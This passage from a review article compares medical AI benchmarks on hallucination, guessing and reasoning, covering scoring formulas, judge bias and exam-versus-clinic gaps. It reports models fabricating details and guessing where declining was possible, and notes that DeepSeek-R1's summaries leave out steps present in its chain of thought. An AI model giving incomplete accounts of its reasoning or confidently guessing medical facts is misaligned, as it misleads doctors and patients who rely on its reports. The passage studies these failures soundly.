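None of these scores is a hallucination rate. Counting expected concepts doesn't penalize a caption for inventing a tumour, and a longer caption has more chances to mention the right concepts. The second score does penalize contradictions, such as naming the wrong lung, but it also drops when a caption leaves something out. A language model assigns this score, and its ratings matched those of medical imaging professionals 70% of the time. The prompts also didn't encourage the tested models to abstain, since they asked for a short answer or a plain yes or no.

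Hong and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question three times. Gemini gave the same answer all three times for 78.3% of questions with thinking on, compared with 87.1% without it. Seed's consistency barely changed, at 91.7% with thinking and 92.5% without. The researchers treat lower consistency as a loss of reliability, because a doctor could get a different answer by asking again.

For calibration, though, some inconsistency can be useful. Treat agreement among the three answers as Gemini's confidence. If the answers to a yes-or-no question aren't all the same, two of the three must agree, so average confidence with thinking on is

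$$0.783 \times 1 + 0.217 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.93$$

With thinking off, Gemini's apparent confidence was about 0.96 and its accuracy was 72%, so it was overconfident by about 24 points. With thinking on, its accuracy was 73% and it was overconfident by about 20 points. Thinking made its answers less stable and its apparent confidence slightly more realistic. Three samples are too few for a good estimate, and the calculation can't show whether the unstable answers were the wrong ones.

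### Guessing among leading models in autumn 2026

Current reasoning models vary widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs without giving models access to search. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero, according to the test's launch article (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

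The test also reports a hallucination rate, with a different denominator from the one Zhao and colleagues use:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In the SimpleQA comparison, turning thinking on raised this rate from 33% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it from 31% to 25% for GPT-5.

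In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% at high effort. Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain the 55-point gap. Differences in how the companies train their models to handle doubt are a more likely cause.

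Results from OpenAI's models support this explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a new version of the test in October removed questions that had become too easy, so guessing may not have increased again.

A model that knows a lot can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. In November 2025, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of all its answers were wrong. Its rate was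 about 1.4 times as high as Claude Fable 5.2's, but it gave about four times as many wrong answers.

These results cover general knowledge. Health is one of the test's six domains, but Artificial Analysis reports domain results only as net scores on a colour scale, with no separate hallucination rate for health. A model that often guesses about law or software may be more careful about medicine, especially if its developer trained it on health conversations, but the overall rates can't show whether it is.

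## Patient dialogues, case reports and records

Exam results carry over only partly to patient conversations and hospital records. An exam question puts the relevant facts in one paragraph and usually lists the possible answers. In conversations and records, facts can be missing, scattered or wrong, and the model often has to write its own answer. Medical reasoning training that raised exam scores by 8 to 20 points brought smaller gains, or none, on real hospital decisions. None of the studies below compares a fully matched pair of reasoning and non-reasoning models, and in the closest pair the reasoning model made twice as many errors.

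### Traps in dialogues and case reports

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 4,695 test items of two kinds. One kind is dialogues from HealthBench that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to include misleading content, which Lu and colleagues call a trap. In one original dialogue, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant says to call emergency services. In the rewritten version, the assistant blames stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home, and the user asks how best to rest. The tested model writes the next reply, so it has to correct bad advice that appears to be its own.

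The case reports come from PMC-Patients, a collection of more than 160,000 patient summaries from published articles. Gemini left each summary unchanged and wrote a plausible question that can't be answered from it. One question is about the "CRHI" of a patient's tumour and how it should guide treatment, but no such index exists. Together, the two sets contain 14 types of trap, including invented drugs, unsafe recommendations, made-up guidelines and outdated treatments.

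Gemini also generated the scoring criteria, about four per item. Two physicians from a panel of 60 reviewed each item to check that the trap was plausible, false and fitted to the surrounding text, and that the criteria matched it. Gemini rewrote criteria that failed, and two more physicians settled any disagreement.

DeepSeek-R1 then judged the answers. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers fail, so a rate of 29.1% doesn't mean that 29.1% of answers contain something false. For example, an answer to the tumour question fails one criterion if it doesn't discuss kidney function.

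| Model | Reasoning model | Dialogues | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Setting not stated | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Setting not stated | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

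The two approximate figures are calculated from the others, which imply that dialogues carry about 30% of the weight in the combined rate.

On case reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 did clearly better than GPT-4.1 and Llama. Long reasoning may help a model check whether a text contains what a question assumes. The advantage disappears in the dialogues, where GPT-4.1 tied with Gemini and beat R1. The study has no matched pair of models with and without long reasoning. Claude and Qwen3, which came first and last, can both run either way.

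The two known reasoning models may also have had an unfair advantage. Gemini wrote the traps and criteria, and R1 judged every answer, including its own. The physicians reviewed the test items but not R1's verdicts. Such an advantage can't explain why Claude came first, since Claude had neither role.

Every item contains a trap, so the rates don't measure how often these models would hallucinate in ordinary use, but they are consistent with the earlier tests of planted details. In the dialogues, invented entities and invented sources often misled most of the models.

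### Grading the reasoning step by step

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, graded models' written reasoning as well as their answers. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, contains 1,453 cases that GPT-4o restructured from published case reports. They tested five models, all of which they class as reasoning models, so the study has no non-reasoning baseline.

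Each model had to summarise its reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o graded the summary as follows:

1. It labelled each step as restating the case, repeating an earlier step, irrelevant, or adding something useful. Only useful steps counted from here on.
2. For each useful step it generated search terms, summarised the top three web pages, and decided whether the step was consistent with them.
3. It split the reasoning in the original case report into steps and looked for each one in the model's summary.

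Factuality is the share of useful steps that are correct, and completeness is the share of the case report's steps that the model included. If a model writes ten steps, of which eight are useful and seven of those eight are correct, its factuality is 7/8, or 87.5%. If it includes three of the case report's four steps, its completeness is 75%. Human evaluators checked GPT-4o's decisions on 100 sampled cases for each of the three decision types and found them correct 98%, 99% and 90% of the time.

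A web search is a good way to check general claims, such as which diseases cause a symptom. It is less likely to catch an invented detail about the patient, such as a made-up potassium level, because no web page would contradict it. The factuality scores may therefore miss some fabrications.

The first figure in each table cell is for diagnosis with all the patient's test results. The second is for a harder setting, in which the model saw the history and examination and could request tests only once.

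| Model | Factuality | Completeness | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98.2% → 87.2% | 83.3% → 54.5% | 86.8% → 68.6% |
| Baichuan-M1 14B (medical) | 96.8% → 88.6% | 75.1% → 53.4% | 84.4% → 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% → 87.2% | 78.3% → 54.9% | 89.8% → 71.8% |
| o3-mini | 94.9% → 83.2% | 75.4% → 50.9% | 83.9% → 65.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.0% → 88.1% | 80.0% → 66.9% | 85.1% → 63.7% |

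If errors were independent, about a third of responses with eight useful steps would contain at least one error at a factuality of 95%, and about two-thirds would at 87%.

No model requested more than 44% of the tests the doctors had run. Factuality then fell for every model except QwQ. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that missing results make hallucination more likely. Completeness fell much further, although some of the missing steps must have concerned tests whose results the model never saw.

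R1's summaries left out some steps that its reasoning had included. When R1 was given all the test results, its summary included 78% of the case report's steps, while its chain of thought included 91% and was about equally factual. A doctor who reads only the summary would miss the steps that appear only in the chain of thought.

Correct reasoning steps didn't guarantee a correct treatment plan. In the treatment cases, at least 94% of each model's useful steps were factually correct, but only 21% to 31% of the plans were correct. The true share of correct plans could be higher, because GPT-4o's judgments were right for only 84% of the plans that people checked, and many patients have more than one suitable treatment.

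### Questions about discharge summaries

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) uses 962 questions about real patients' discharge summaries, with answers that clinicians verified. One question is whether a patient's haemoglobin improved between two dates. BioMistral, a medical model, correctly reported a rise from 9.0 to 11.6 but concluded that the level had not improved.

Liao and colleagues count wrong answers as hallucinations. GPT-4o labelled almost all of BioMistral's 348 wrong answers as factual errors but found a fabricated source in only 5.2% of them, so the accuracy figures below mostly reflect misread records. The middle columns show results for two chain-of-thought prompts, one that has the model give evidence before its answer and one that has it answer before explaining. In the last column, the model reviewed its own answer and, if it found an error, tried again using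 an example from another case.

| Model | Question only | Evidence first | Answer first | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 92.6% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| BioMistral 7B | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 50.8% |

The distilled model and Llama, the same nearly matched pair as in MedHallu, answered 23.1% and 10.9% of the questions wrongly, a gap far too large to be chance. Their different instruction training may have contributed, and so may unfinished answers, since Liao and colleagues capped responses at 8,096 tokens. *MediQAl* reports that open reasoning models were still reasoning after 8,192 tokens on French exam questions.

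Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model, probably also reasoned at length, since it took 10 to 15 seconds per question, like the distilled model, while Qwen2.5 took about five. The two Qwen models are from different generations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, Qwen3's score makes it unlikely that long reasoning in itself prevents a model from reading records accurately.

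Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects. Four of the five models were less accurate when asked for evidence first, though most of the changes were no larger than the variation between test rounds. The MIT-led study was more encouraging, with chain-of-thought prompts reducing hallucination in 86% of comparisons. Self-review helped the distilled model more than either prompt did, but the model still made more errors than Llama did without help.

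### From exam scores to hospital decisions

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested small models on both exams and real decisions. Their benchmark, MR-Bench, draws on 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task the model identifies the medication missing from a patient's prescriptions, and in the other it chooses the procedures the patient needed. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be correct. Many of the wrong drugs would interact dangerously with the right one.

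MedQA in the table is the US licensing exam set, and JMED is a set of questions in Chinese based on realistic clinical cases.

| Model | Built on | MedQA | JMED | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 58.2% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 51.8% | 42.5% | 28.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
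| AlphaMed-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| UltraMedical-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 44.7% | 40.9% |

Scores on MR-Bench are much lower than on MedQA, partly because picking every correct option out of eight is harder than picking one out of five. MR-Bench also treats what the hospital did as the right answer, so a reasonable alternative counts as an error. Comparing each model with the one it was built on avoids most of these problems.

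m1, AlphaMed and the HuatuoGPT-o1 models were all trained in medical reasoning, so each forms a nearly matched pair with its original model, although the training also added medical content. Both reasoning models built on Qwen improved on the exam, m1 by almost 14 points, but neither changed by more than about a point on MR-Bench. The reasoning models built on Llama improved on both tests, but gained less than half as much on MR-Bench as on the exam. UltraMedical, which was trained on medical preference data, improved more on MR-Bench than either Llama reasoning model, so the gains may come from medical training rather than reasoning.

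Among larger models, GPT-5 with thinking scored 64.1% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. All these figures measure accuracy, so a model could score well here and still fabricate information when writing a note.

Exams also present information in a fixed order, unlike clinical work. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study of 2,400 real cases in which models were sensitive to the amount and order of information they received.

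### When the case includes an image

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors on 7,031 questions about medical images to three stages: describing the image, recalling medical knowledge, and combining the two. To test a later stage on its own, Yang and colleagues gave the model reference text for the earlier ones. All 11 models hallucinated most when describing the image. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, hallucinated in 25.8% of image descriptions, 4.0% of knowledge statements and 2.3% of conclusions. One Qwen model wrote the reference text and another judged the answers, so some valid descriptions may have counted as errors.

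The study has no matched pair. But if models make most of their errors when reading the image, more reasoning afterwards can correct few of them, which may be why thinking barely changed accuracy in the radiology comparison.

### Why exam results may not carry over

Models may have seen public exam questions in training. Qiu and colleagues used only case reports published after July 2024 to reduce this risk, but they can't rule it out because some developers don't disclose when their training data ends. They also suggest that models diagnosed well from complete test results because the task resembles exam datasets that developers have already optimised for. The MR-Bench results fit this explanation, since training helped most on the exam. Ren and colleagues also found many faulty questions in MedQA that refer to an image the dataset doesn't include.

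Multiple-choice questions give a model little opportunity to invent something, because it only has to pick from the listed answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* reports that every model got more than 95% of its multiple-choice questions right, while the best result on short factual answers was 30%. When the models interpreted hearing tests, 35.4% of responses contained a critical error. The questions differed between formats, so the answer options don't explain the whole gap, but someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores would not have expected these errors.

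Most of this evidence also comes from questions in English, and reasoning training may not transfer to other languages. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 20 points higher than Llama on the American exam but 7 points lower on the Chinese questions in JMED. On the same Chinese questions, AlphaMed scored 13 points lower than Llama and UltraMedical 2 points higher. Ren and colleagues attribute the low JMED scores to training data that is mostly in English. However, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on the French questions in MediQAl, 67.0% to 63.3%. *MedBench v5* (2026) includes real Chinese telemedicine conversations with images that patients uploaded, which would allow a more realistic test.

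Open-ended tests usually use a model as the judge, and the choice of judge can affect scores more than the differences between the models tested. Ren and colleagues scored the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to 500 HealthBench conversations at 0.247 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.420 with GPT-4.1 mini.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In Med-HEAL, BioMistral invented a fall as the cause of a patient's fracture and named the wrong operation. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer wrong, but its explanation discussed a drug's name and the usual operation for such fractures, not the hip replacement in the patient's record. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports strong agreement with experts when the judge receives expert-written reasoning for each question, which may partly remedy this.

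Results also go out of date quickly. Lu and colleagues published their MHB results in March 2026, when the version of GPT-4.1 they tested was 11 months old. Errors on OpenAI's hard health conversations fell sharply between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, which were released about four months apart. Small models have improved too. Across the eight exam-style benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, the general model Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 62.5%, higher than every medical model they tested, including models twice its size.

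In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and Lee found that successive generations of models kept settling on one diagnosis too early instead of keeping several possibilities open. Models optimised for reasoning did better overall, but the researchers still judged them unready for safe clinical use.
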